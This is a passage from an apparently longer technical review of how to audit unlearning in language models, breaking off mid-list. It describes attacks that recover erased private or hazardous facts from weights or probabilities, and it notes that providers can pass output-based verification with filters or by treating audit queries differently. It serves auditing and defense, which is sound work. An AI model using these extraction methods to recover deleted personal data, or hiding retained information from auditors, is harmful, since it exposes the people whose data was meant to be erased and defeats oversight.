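### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a fictitious family. The fact to erase is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that no longer states this may still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. The rule

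(X's husband is Z) and (Y's father is Z) → (X's child is Y)

then brings the erased fact back.

Let K be the facts that the model knew at first, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules. The deductive closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that the rules can derive from them, in one step or several. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

In the example, a developer has to remove the target and either of the two supporting facts. This gives two minimal sets, meaning sets that would no longer be enough if any fact were left out. The method's recall is the share of a minimal set that it removed, using the minimal set that gives the highest share. Its accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

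Suppose the model also knew Camila's job, and unlearning removed the target and the job. Recall is then 1/2, because one of the two facts in a minimal set is gone. Accuracy is also 1/2, because the model kept one of the two facts outside that set. Despite a recall of 1/2, Wyatt's parentage still follows from the marriage and his father's name. The target still follows whenever recall is below 1. If it didn't, the removed facts would include a whole minimal set, and recall would be 1.

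Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four language models (trained them further) on these facts, then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much damage. But none of the four methods reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. The closest was gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which kept 77% at that recall. That model lost about 160 of the 700 facts to unlearn one, and a recall of 0.8 doesn't ensure that the target fact is gone. The reported recall may be slightly too low, because finding the best minimal set is computationally hard and Wu and colleagues compared each result with only a sample of minimal sets.

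The rules simplify family relationships. Xavier may have had Wyatt with someone other than Camila, in which case she is not Wyatt's mother. Two of the printed rules for "child" also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. In a real family, the remaining facts would often make the erased one likely but not certain, and a yes-or-no definition doesn't account for degrees of likelihood.

### Searching for the supporting facts

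For a real model, nobody has a list of the facts it knows. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, therefore search for the supporting facts before unlearning. Their method, DUMIC, has four steps:

1. Start from one person in the target fact, ask the model about related people and things, and continue from each of those until a path reaches the other person. Names decoded from the model's intermediate layers extend the search beyond what it writes.
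2. Have a language model judge whether the facts on each path together imply the target, and discard paths containing a fact that the model under test doesn't know with enough confidence.
3. Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path. Removing a fact costs as much as the model's confidence in it.
4. Unlearn these facts and the target with an ordinary method.

In the paper's example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. There are two paths to the sibling fact, one through each parent. The minimum cut removes the facts that Arthur is Ginny's father and Molly is her mother, which have a total confidence of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

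Wang and colleagues chose 100 Harry Potter facts for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Because a path depends on every fact in it, they measured forgetting by how much the model's confidence in the weakest fact fell, as a fraction of its original confidence. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong. For each target, they also checked 30 neighbouring facts that should not change. The table gives both scores for gradient ascent.

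| What the developer unlearns | Forgetting, Qwen | Neighbours unchanged, Qwen | Forgetting, Gemma | Neighbours unchanged, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Gemma's perfect score of 1.000 comes from a badly damaged model, whose score on a reasoning test also fell from 0.814 to zero. The cut prevented this damage, but its score of 0.690 means that many paths remained partly intact. On Qwen, the cut broke almost as many paths as removing everything did, and it preserved only a few more neighbouring facts. Forgetting also got worse as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods, Qwen's score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search found fewer of the paths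 to the added targets.

The score measures confidence in the supporting facts, which is only indirect evidence about whether the model can still derive the target. Even a better search may select facts that nobody asked the developer to erase, such as who Ginny's parents are. In a real case, the smallest set of facts that blocks the derivation may concern people who made no request, or may be on public record, where any user can find them and put them back into the prompt.

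### Unlearned models as agents

Many companies use language models as agents, programs in which a model plans, calls tools such as a database search, reads the results and then answers. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what unlearning achieves in such a program. The researchers generated 5,000 fictitious people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and marked 1,000 of them for forgetting. In each experiment, the details to be forgotten were in only one place: the model's weights, the prompt, a collection of text passages or a database.

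For every query they read six outputs, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tool results, its final answer and a summary they requested afterwards. They counted a leak if the detail appeared in any of the six. Checking more than the final answer makes a large difference when the details are in the weights. Before any unlearning, the Llama-3.1-8B agent revealed them in its final answer for 15% of queries, and the figure rose to 68% with the summary included.

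When the details were in the database, a method that filters the model's reasoning cut leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46%. The overall leak rate stayed at about 86%, because the date of birth still appeared in what the database returned to the agent. Yu and colleagues also found that tests of the weights correctly detected nothing in models that had never learned the details, while agents built on the Llama model leaked them from the prompt or the stored documents on 22% to 86% of queries. This is more a failure of the product than of unlearning, since the obvious remedy is to delete the record from the database. But it means a company can't certify an agent by testing only its weights.

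The harder test is of the weights, where unlearning is supposed to work. Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods on three models and gave each a score:

K-Score = (1 − leakage) × (1 − change on retained people) × (1 − added breakdowns).

Leakage is the average share of the detail that someone who sees all six outputs could read. A breakdown is a run in which the agent fails to produce a usable final answer. Multiplying the factors stops a method from getting a high score by making the agent break down.

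| Model | No unlearning | Best of the 20 methods | Retrained reference | Methods with collapsed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.210 | 0.763 (FLAT) | 0.669 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.486 | 0.726 (RMU) | 0.871 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.231 | 0.743 (LoKU) | 0.927 | 5 |

FLAT trains the model to refuse, RMU disturbs its activations on the topics to be erased, and LoKU changes only a small set of added weights. A different method scored best on each model, so a ranking from one model does not reliably predict the ranking on another. An agent counts as collapsed if it breaks down on at least half of the queries. The Llama agent met this threshold before any unlearning, so the collapses recorded for it are hard to interpret. This also helps explain how FLAT could outscore the retrained reference, whose agent broke down on 63% of queries.

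One method did very well, scoring 0.911 on Mistral and 0.920 on Qwen, but it left every detail in the weights. It scrambles a person's name in the query before the model processes it. However, Yu and colleagues gave it a perfect list of the people to be forgotten.

Leakage from an agent can also be low because the agent breaks down. A Llama model trained to reply "I don't know" had a leakage of 0.068, practically the same as the retrained reference's 0.067. But its agent broke down on 98% of queries, and when the same model had to choose between four possible values, it chose the right one 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the retrained reference. An auditor who had tested only the agent would have missed that the model retained the details. The agent tests were also lenient, because they used a fixed set of questions and took only the model's most likely text each time. Sampling many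 answers may reveal more.

### Training on some erased facts to recover others

Multiple-choice questions can show that a fact is still there, but a model may learn to fail those too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a stricter definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with weights that were no different, apart from the chance involved in training. In symbols,

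I(unlearned weights; correct answer) = 0,

where I is the mutual information. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. The developer unlearns a set of facts that don't help anyone guess each other.
2. The auditor splits these facts at random into a training part T and a test part V.
3. The auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
4. The auditor asks the model about V.

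If unlearning trained the model to suppress such facts in general, training on T may undo this for V as well. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on V after this training, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training.

T and V have to be independent so that training on T doesn't teach the model the answers in V. Suppose T contained the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and V contained the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. A model that had lost all three could learn the first two from T and deduce the third, and the auditor would wrongly report that the model had recovered it. With independent facts, T can be large without this risk. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. To check for independence, they took a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the others. Its best accuracy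 was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

They tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of historical events, exam questions and hazardous knowledge, all of which the model had learned in its original training. When unlearning left the model's other knowledge largely intact, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods, so unlearning had made most of the targeted knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

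The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the methods, though still high for RMU. A rate of 35% may mean that almost nothing was recovered, because the ratio includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 80%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% has a recovery rate of 31%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that such changes are easier to undo, but they tried only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, experiments with invented people, including the family facts and K-Bench, make unlearning look easier than it is for facts from the original training.

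Deeb and Roger also checked the attack on a model that certainly still held its facts. They trained birthdays into the first half of the network's layers, froze those layers, and let unlearning change only the second half. Accuracy on the erased birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. A failed attack is weaker evidence because, as they point out, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on the facts in T might not recover those in V.

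### Reading erased details from the probabilities

An auditor can sometimes recover a fact without further training the model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes an attack that uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer. If that probability falls too far, the correct answer becomes the least likely one, and an auditor can identify it. For example, suppose the next character of a postcode must be a digit, and the unlearned model gives nine of the digits about 11% each and the digit 7 almost nothing. An auditor who knows that the developer used gradient ascent will guess 7.

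The researchers taught two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five established unlearning methods. After one version of gradient ascent, DeepSeek produced nonsense when asked for a postcode, but choosing the least likely valid character at each step recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes. The same procedure had no systematic effect on a model retrained without the details, so the recovery was not due to luck. However, the 97% figure comes from only five people, each with four versions of the question.

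Training the model to refuse leaves the correct answer likely, so the auditor takes the opposite approach. The auditor rules out refusals by allowing only valid characters, then picks the most likely one. For birth years, this reduced the average error from 0.82 to 0.03, where 1 means the guess is at least 20 years off. For social insurance numbers, the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.33.

Taking the most likely valid character recovered little from models unlearned by negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. But the best of the model's most likely candidates for a postcode was closer to the correct one than the best of an equal number of random guesses. Some information therefore remained, though an attacker would need many attempts to use it. More elaborate unlearning methods might leave less obvious traces, in which case the failure of these decoding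 rules would not show that the information was gone.

### Replacing activations

Activation patching can show how far into the network an erased fact survives. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each passing its activations to the next. The auditor runs the unlearned model on a question about the fact and saves its activations after one layer, at every position in the prompt. The auditor then runs the original model on the same question, replaces its activations after that layer with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the answer is correct, the saved activations were enough for those layers to produce it.

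This is an intervention, like moving an applicant from A to B, except that it sets values inside the model. It needs a control, because the original model's later layers may look up the fact by themselves. The natural control is to repeat the procedure with activations from a retrained reference. Suppose a network has 32 layers, the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, and patching gives these results:

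| Patched after layer | Activations from the unlearned model | Activations from the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 28 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

After layer 4, both columns are high because the remaining 28 layers of the original model can supply the fact. After layer 28, the columns are far apart. The unlearned model has evidently computed the answer by then, and its last four layers suppress it. Someone who tested only the final answer would see 0.03 in both cases. With deep removal, the two columns would be similar at every layer.

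A low probability after patching is harder to interpret, because the original model's later layers were trained on that model's own activations. If unlearning stores the fact in a different form, those layers may fail to decode it even though other layers could. This is a particular concern with RMU, which works by disturbing activations. Patching also requires the original model and full access to both models' activations, so it is a test for developers or auditors working inside the company.

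### Separating removed from remaining information

Partial information decomposition compares the same two models without changing either. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, the information in question is whether a text belongs to the forget set. If half of the texts do, knowing this for certain is worth one bit. The decomposition splits what the activations reveal about it:

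original model's information = removed + residual,

unlearned model's information = new + residual.

The residual part is the information that can be read from both models' activations. It was estimated by training a simple classifier on each model's last layer, with a penalty whenever the two classifiers disagreed. Whatever the classifiers could predict under this penalty counts as shared. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is evidence that unlearning failed, but a low value is not evidence that it succeeded.

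For a Llama model trained to forget invented authors, the residual was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after negative preference optimization and 0.08 after RMU. It was 0.002 in a model retrained without the authors, which shows that the measure doesn't indicate a failure to forget where there is none. Across three model families, the residual's correlation with the success of fine-tuning attacks was 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership inference score.

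The order of these numbers is more reliable than their sizes. All the methods started from the same original model, so removed and residual information should add up to the same total for each method, but the reported figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU.

RMU's good result also conflicts with the training attack, which recovered most of what RMU had supposedly erased. The two studies used different models and facts, but a simpler explanation is that the classifiers read only the last layer, while the attack can use anything in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers do badly on RMU's activations even though skilful prompts can still extract the knowledge. A model could also lose the information that a text was in the forget set but still know the fact the text states.

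### Whether hidden facts matter

As with features, one can object that information in a network is harmless if it never affects an answer. A developer whose model withstands every prompt might reasonably ask why the weights should matter. Deeb and Roger partly agree. They say that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access, and that removing it completely is a stronger property.

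The best reply is that models change. A company that uses unlearning to erase a fact from a model in March may fine-tune that model for a new task in June, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. The training attack shows that fine-tuning can restore erased facts that are not in the new training data. The attack trained the model on other erased facts, which an ordinary update would not contain, but *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few harmless examples reversed unlearning.

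This reply is stronger for some tests than others. Recovering a fact by training demonstrates what people worry about, whereas a successful classifier shows only that something is readable. A classifier's success correlates with later attacks, which makes it a useful warning, but a developer could fairly ask for a demonstration before retraining a large model. A provider can also respond to the objection by repeating the behavioural tests after every update, and by fine-tuning a copy on harmless data before release to see whether the fact returns. If the provider promised that the information is gone from the model, however, a fact that remains there breaks the promise even if it never resurfaces.

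### Why interventions on text are unsettled

For the loan model, the auditor changed an applicant's location, recomputed the commute and compared the two scores. This kind of edit is harder to make in text, which has no columns. Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a model that reads clinical notes has stopped using the name of the hospital, and one note reads: "Seen at St Anne's by Dr Okafor. Came by ferry. Scan shows a shadow on the left lung. Review in the Thursday clinic."

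Replacing "St Anne's" with "Northgate" tests only the direct effect. If the patient had really gone to Northgate, she would have seen another doctor, and she might have come by bus or had her review on another day. The shadow on her lung should stay, but a different scanner might have shown it less clearly, and a different doctor might have described it in other words. Someone has to decide whether the hospital affects each phrase, and nobody has settled how to do this. A causal graph of named variables doesn't help until someone has also decided which words express which variable.

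The auditor could have a language model rewrite the note as if it came from Northgate, but this would hide the decisions and leave them unresolved. Changing the hospital in a table doesn't change a clean model's prediction. A rewritten note, however, may also differ in length, tone or word order, and these differences can change the prediction even if the model ignores hospitals.

As a control, the auditor can measure this noise by rewording each note without changing the hospital. If moving patients to Northgate changes the predicted risk by 0.06 on average and rewording alone changes it by 0.05, there is little evidence that the hospital matters. But the auditor can no longer expect a clean model to score zero, and a small real effect may be impossible to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

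For erased facts, it isn't clear that the input is the right place to intervene, because a question about Camila's children contains no field that holds the answer. The intervention would have to change the fact in the training data, as in the example of an organization founded in 1949 instead of 1948. A direct test requires training one model on each version, unlearning the fact from both and checking whether anyone can tell the resulting models apart. This is feasible for invented facts that a developer adds by fine-tuning, but hardly feasible for facts that a large model learned in its original training.

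## How many queries an audit needs

An outside auditor gathers evidence by querying the model, and many providers charge for each query or limit the number per minute. The query budget, the number of queries the auditor can make, determines how many people, channels or prompts a test can cover. A chatbot's answers vary, so the number of queries needed is calculated differently than for a model that always returns the same score for the same applicant.

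### Counting the calls

For each person, CAFÉ makes two calls for the total effect, two for the direct effect and two for each channel. The loan example needed only four calls because the applicant already lived at A, so the three comparisons shared a starting point. Comparisons rarely share a starting point when the target is numeric, because CAFÉ by default compares the 10th and 90th percentiles.

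If some descendants are categories, CAFÉ averages the model's answers over r random draws. The direct pair needs no repeats, because every input except the target keeps its actual value. For n people and c channels, the cost is

calls = n × (2r + 2 + 2rc).

The table works this out for 240 people.

| What the auditor measures | One draw | Two draws |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect only | 480 | 960 |
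| Total and direct effects | 960 | 1,440 |
| Total, direct and ten channel effects | 5,760 | 11,040 |

At 60 calls a minute and two draws, measuring the total effect takes 16 minutes and the full audit takes about three hours. Testing three pairs of locations instead of one would triple either time. Analyzing subgroups takes no extra calls, because the auditor can average the effects already measured for the people in each group. But a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has only 24 members, so reliable results for small groups require a larger sample.

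In Mazhar and Galhotra's experiments, a full CAFÉ audit of one target with 240 people took 6,240 to 31,200 calls, including some to the original model. KernelSHAP took about 2.5 million calls for the same people, which would take 29 days at 60 calls a minute. It tried 256 combinations of inputs per person and averaged each one over other people's values. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, since one run scores every input, while the CAFÉ figures are for a single target.

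CAFÉ makes most of its calls for diagnosis. Leaving out the channel probes cut the number of calls by 92% on the Insurance network and 81% on ALARM.

Mazhar and Galhotra also capped the number of calls and had each method rank all the features by influence, using as many people as the cap allowed. With 25,000 calls, CAFÉ ordered 91.4% of pairs correctly on Insurance and 87.5% on ALARM. A full audit reached 93.6% and 95.1%, and 100,000 calls were enough to match it. KernelSHAP got only 60% right with 100,000 calls. The parity gap needed the fewest calls, 480, but it was 13 to 24 percentage points below CAFÉ's score at 25,000 calls, and more calls can't improve it because it already uses everyone in the sample.

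### Staged audits

Detection takes far fewer queries than diagnosis, so an auditor can measure the total effect first and run the other probes only if the result calls for them. If the tolerance is zero, any detected influence is a reason to continue. With a higher tolerance, a model can pass because its channels offset each other, so Mazhar and Galhotra suggest running channel probes on models that pass narrowly.

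A narrow pass is an imperfect warning sign, though, because it depends on the tolerance. The planted model whose channels of about ±0.5 nearly cancel, leaving a total of 0.03, passes fairly narrowly with a tolerance of 0.05 but comfortably with one of 0.20. If the model's answers don't vary, a better rule is to investigate any total above zero. The auditor doesn't have to probe everyone, since 40 people are plenty for finding effects of around 0.5. Ten channel probes on 40 people take 1,600 calls with two draws. The direct probe is worth running even when the total is zero, because a direct effect can cancel the channels exactly.

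Mazhar and Galhotra earlier proposed testing the riskiest paths first, such as those that failed in a previous release, and reusing test inputs across releases. Reuse is easy with CAFÉ because the altered applicants depend on the graph and the mechanisms, which stay the same when the lender updates its model.

An auditor can also add applicants until the answer is clear, but the number needed rises steeply as the average effect gets closer to the tolerance. In an earlier example, 400 applicants had an average effect of 0.06, give or take 0.012, and the tolerance was 0.05. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.01, the gap between the average and the tolerance, takes 576 applicants. If the average were 0.051, the margin would have to be 0.001, which takes 57,600 applicants.

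In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied fairness audits that update the evidence after every query. These audits often could not reach a verdict on models close to the tolerance within a realistic number of queries. They need stricter limits than an ordinary 95% interval, because an auditor who checks the interval after every query has many chances to stop on a chance result. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their own limits as working thresholds and do not claim exact error rates for them.

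### What clean answers show

A chatbot usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so a question that gets a harmless answer today may bring out the erased fact tomorrow. If a prompt leaks the fact with probability p, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, an auditor can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting it equal to 5% gives the upper bound

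p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

At 95% confidence, 300 clean answers rule out leak rates above 1%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. Three clean answers only rule out rates above 63%. Even a 1% leak rate is not very reassuring for a secret, since someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it.

The bound holds only for the prompts sampled. Suppose one in 50 of the phrasings in an auditor's pool always brings out the fact and the others never do. An auditor who picks one phrasing at random and collects 300 answers to it has a 98% chance of finding nothing. Collecting one answer to each of 300 randomly chosen phrasings would reveal the leak more than 99% of the time. Either way, the auditor learns nothing about kinds of phrasing that aren't in the pool.

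Similar prompts also count for less than their number suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction,

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per family of paraphrases and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 300 prompts in families of ten and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about 158, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a published bound.

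Better attempts can save far more calls than larger samples. Let q₁ be the chance that an attempt extracts the fact from a model that still holds it, and q₀ the chance that it produces the fact from a model that doesn't, for example by a lucky guess. Each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model still holds the fact by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failure divides the odds by nine. Kaur calculates that the same reduction takes about 4,400 failures when q₁ = 0.001 and q₀ = 0.0005. An attempt may be a long conversation in which the auditor adapts each question to the last answer, but the whole conversation counts as one trial, however many calls it takes.

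In an unlearning audit, an estimate of q₁ measured on the original model may be too optimistic, because unlearning may have blocked exactly the prompts that worked on that model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get past the 3/n limit. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if no such answer appears, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. In tests with dangerous chemistry and biology questions, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are tested. Most of the experiments also relied on the model's probabilities, which many interfaces don't return.

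### Unlearned models under repeated sampling

Many unlearning tests check only the model's most likely answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled answers from a Llama 2 model that had undergone unlearning of Harry Potter. Its most likely answers appeared to leak nothing, but some of the sampled answers were correct, and for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. An upper bound can be that high just because the sample is small, so the correct answers are stronger evidence that information remains.

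Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their score, leak@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers reveals the fact. If c of n sampled answers leak, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Two leaks in 200 answers give 1% for one attempt and about 10% for ten.

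The experiment used the TOFU benchmark, where a small Llama model has to forget 20 of 200 invented authors. With 20 questions per forgotten author and 200 answers per question, testing one model takes 80,000 answers. The table gives the average leak@k over the questions.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
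| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which repeatedly samples the model's own answers and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

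They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. That looks too strong, because the retrained model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet in 128 attempts it gave a correct answer to 62% of the questions, presumably by guessing. Most of NPO's 0.745 could therefore also come from guessing. GradDiff's 0.835 is harder to explain that way, while BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model.

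In one example, from a benchmark of BBC news articles, the question is which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article guessed the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts. Someone who gets 64 different numbers doesn't know which is right unless they can check them, as they could with a password.

RULE does far better than the retrained model, but it trains on the test questions, so other questions about the same authors would be a harder test.

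Sampling settings also affect how much leakage an audit finds. Reisizadeh and colleagues varied temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and top-p, which excludes the least likely words. When both were set to 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more attempts. Top-p had the larger effect. An auditor should sample at the highest temperature and top-p that users can choose.

### What the interface returns

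A single pair of calls can reveal a tiny effect if the lender's interface returns the full score, but it will miss most effects if the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse". Suppose the lender refuses applicants who score above 0.50, and scores at A are spread evenly between 0 and 0.80. If moving from A to B adds 0.20 to each score, the decision changes only for applicants who start between 0.30 and 0.50, a quarter of the total. An applicant whose score rises from 0.15 to 0.35 is approved both times.

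With an effect of 0.01, 1.25% of decisions change, so an auditor who tests 240 people has a 5% chance of seeing no changed decisions. With an effect of 0.001, that chance is 74%.

In the Insurance and ALARM experiments, the unlearning method FOUL shrank the features' influence by a factor of 20 to 55, so the features rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction. The parity gap, which counts those predictions, therefore ranked features no better than chance. CAFÉ, which uses the scores, still ordered 86% and 89% of pairs correctly.

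An auditor who sees only decisions can look for the point where the decision changes. For example, the auditor can lower an applicant's income until the lender refuses, first at A and then at B. If the limit is 2,400 euros a month at A and 2,900 at B, location still matters. Halving a range of 5,000 euros ten times locates each limit to within about 5 euros, so the audit needs 20 calls per applicant instead of two. This method works only if more income never hurts an applicant's chances.

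Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use the same idea to detect whether a provider has changed a language model. At the lowest temperature, most prompts always get the same first word, even after a small change to the model. But when two words are almost equally likely, even a tiny change can affect which one the model picks. To find such prompts, they send random prompts three times each and keep those whose answers differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial interfaces they tested. Detecting a change then cost about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods.

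Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or word fragments). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that repeatedly sends the letter "x" and compares the average log-probabilities of the first token of the answer. At GPT-4.1 prices, running this test every hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read only text. It was also better at detecting small changes.

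Both methods only detect that a model has changed, which is much easier than finding out whether it still knows a fact. Log-probabilities can help with the harder task too. Suppose an interface lists the 20 most likely first tokens, and the last of them has a probability of 0.1%. If the erased name isn't on the list, the chance that an answer to this prompt begins with it is at most 0.1%. Establishing that limit by sampling would take about 3,000 answers, none of them containing the name. The model could still give the name later in the answer, so the auditor has to check several possible openings.

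Access to log-probabilities varies by provider. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 and Google's Vertex AI the top five, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Later in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers.

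More detailed output doesn't always reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that scores could greatly reduce it in some fairness audits but made little difference close to the tolerance.

### Noisy answers

Even a returned score may vary between identical requests, as GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" did in August 2025. According to Chauvin and colleagues, this can happen because a provider processes requests in batches, where they affect each other's results, or sends them to different hardware.

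Such noise is a problem for any test that averages absolute differences. If the errors in two answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average absolute difference between the answers is

2s/√π ≈ 1.13 s,

even if the model ignores the target completely. With s = 0.02, a clean model gets an influence of about 0.023. Testing more people only makes this wrong figure more precise, and with a tolerance of zero the model fails. Repeating each call 100 times and averaging reduces the figure to 0.0023, but at 100 times the cost.

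Mazhar and Galhotra cache answers so that identical queries always get the same one. For their clean models, both versions of a person are the same query, so caching removes the noise completely. An outside auditor may not be able to do this. If the lender's form still has a location field that the model ignores, the two queries look different to the auditor, who can't know that the stored answer applies to both.

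A tolerance well above the noise also works. At a tolerance of 0.05, a clean model passes easily when s = 0.02 but fails when s = 0.05, because its apparent influence is then 0.056. The auditor therefore needs to measure the noise first, by sending the same input twice for each of a number of people.

Subtracting this baseline from the average absolute difference doesn't recover the true effect. If the true effect is 0.02 for everyone and s is 0.02, the average absolute difference is about 0.028. Subtracting 0.023 leaves 0.005, a quarter of the true effect. Subtraction does work with squared differences, because their average is the average squared effect plus 2s². In this example the average is 0.0012, and subtracting 2s², which is 0.0008, leaves 0.0004, the square of 0.02.

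## Auditing a model whose provider controls the answers

More queries reduce sampling error, but the provider still decides which model runs, what happens to a question before it reaches the model, and what happens to the answer before the auditor sees it.

### Filtering and forgetting

Suppose two companies have to erase the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The first retrains its model without the fact. The second leaves its model unchanged and adds a filter that replaces any answer naming Wyatt as Camila's child with "I don't know". If the retrained model also replies "I don't know", an auditor who questions both systems gets the same answers.

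Let M be the unchanged model, F the filter and R the retrained model. If

F(M(x)) = R(x)

for every input x that the auditor sends, any score computed from the answers is the same for both systems. This applies to accuracy, membership inference and leak rates alike, so a better statistic doesn't help. A new input helps only if the filter fails on it, for example because the question is in another language.

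The name-scrambling method in the K-Bench experiments was a real case, since it scored well but left every detail in the weights.

A filter can be enough for a feature such as location, because the criterion in *CAFÉ* concerns only the predictions. For a record or a fact, a filter is enough only if the provider promised to keep the information from users, not to remove it from the model. The same model may run in another product without the filter, or someone may obtain its weights. The filter also needs a description of what to block, so the provider may have to keep part of the information it was asked to delete.

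*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* argues that methods that change only a model's inputs or outputs are often not enough to comply with the GDPR. Whether or not regulators agree, a provider that uses a filter should at least describe it as a filter.

An auditor also has to assume that the provider treats audit queries like any others. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider could deceive output-based verifiers of image classifiers in most trials. Xue and colleagues distinguish such behavioural verification from parametric verification, which involves looking for the deleted data inside the model.

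### Comparing activations before and after deletion

Zhou and colleagues propose Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which examines the model's internal activations. The auditor runs the old and the new model on the deleted images and on an equal number of retained images. The retained images serve as a control, because any update to a model changes its activations somewhat. If the request covers individual images, the retained images come from the same classes.

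For each image, RUV compares the two models' activations in four ways:

- Activation route shift measures how much the set of strongly active units has changed.
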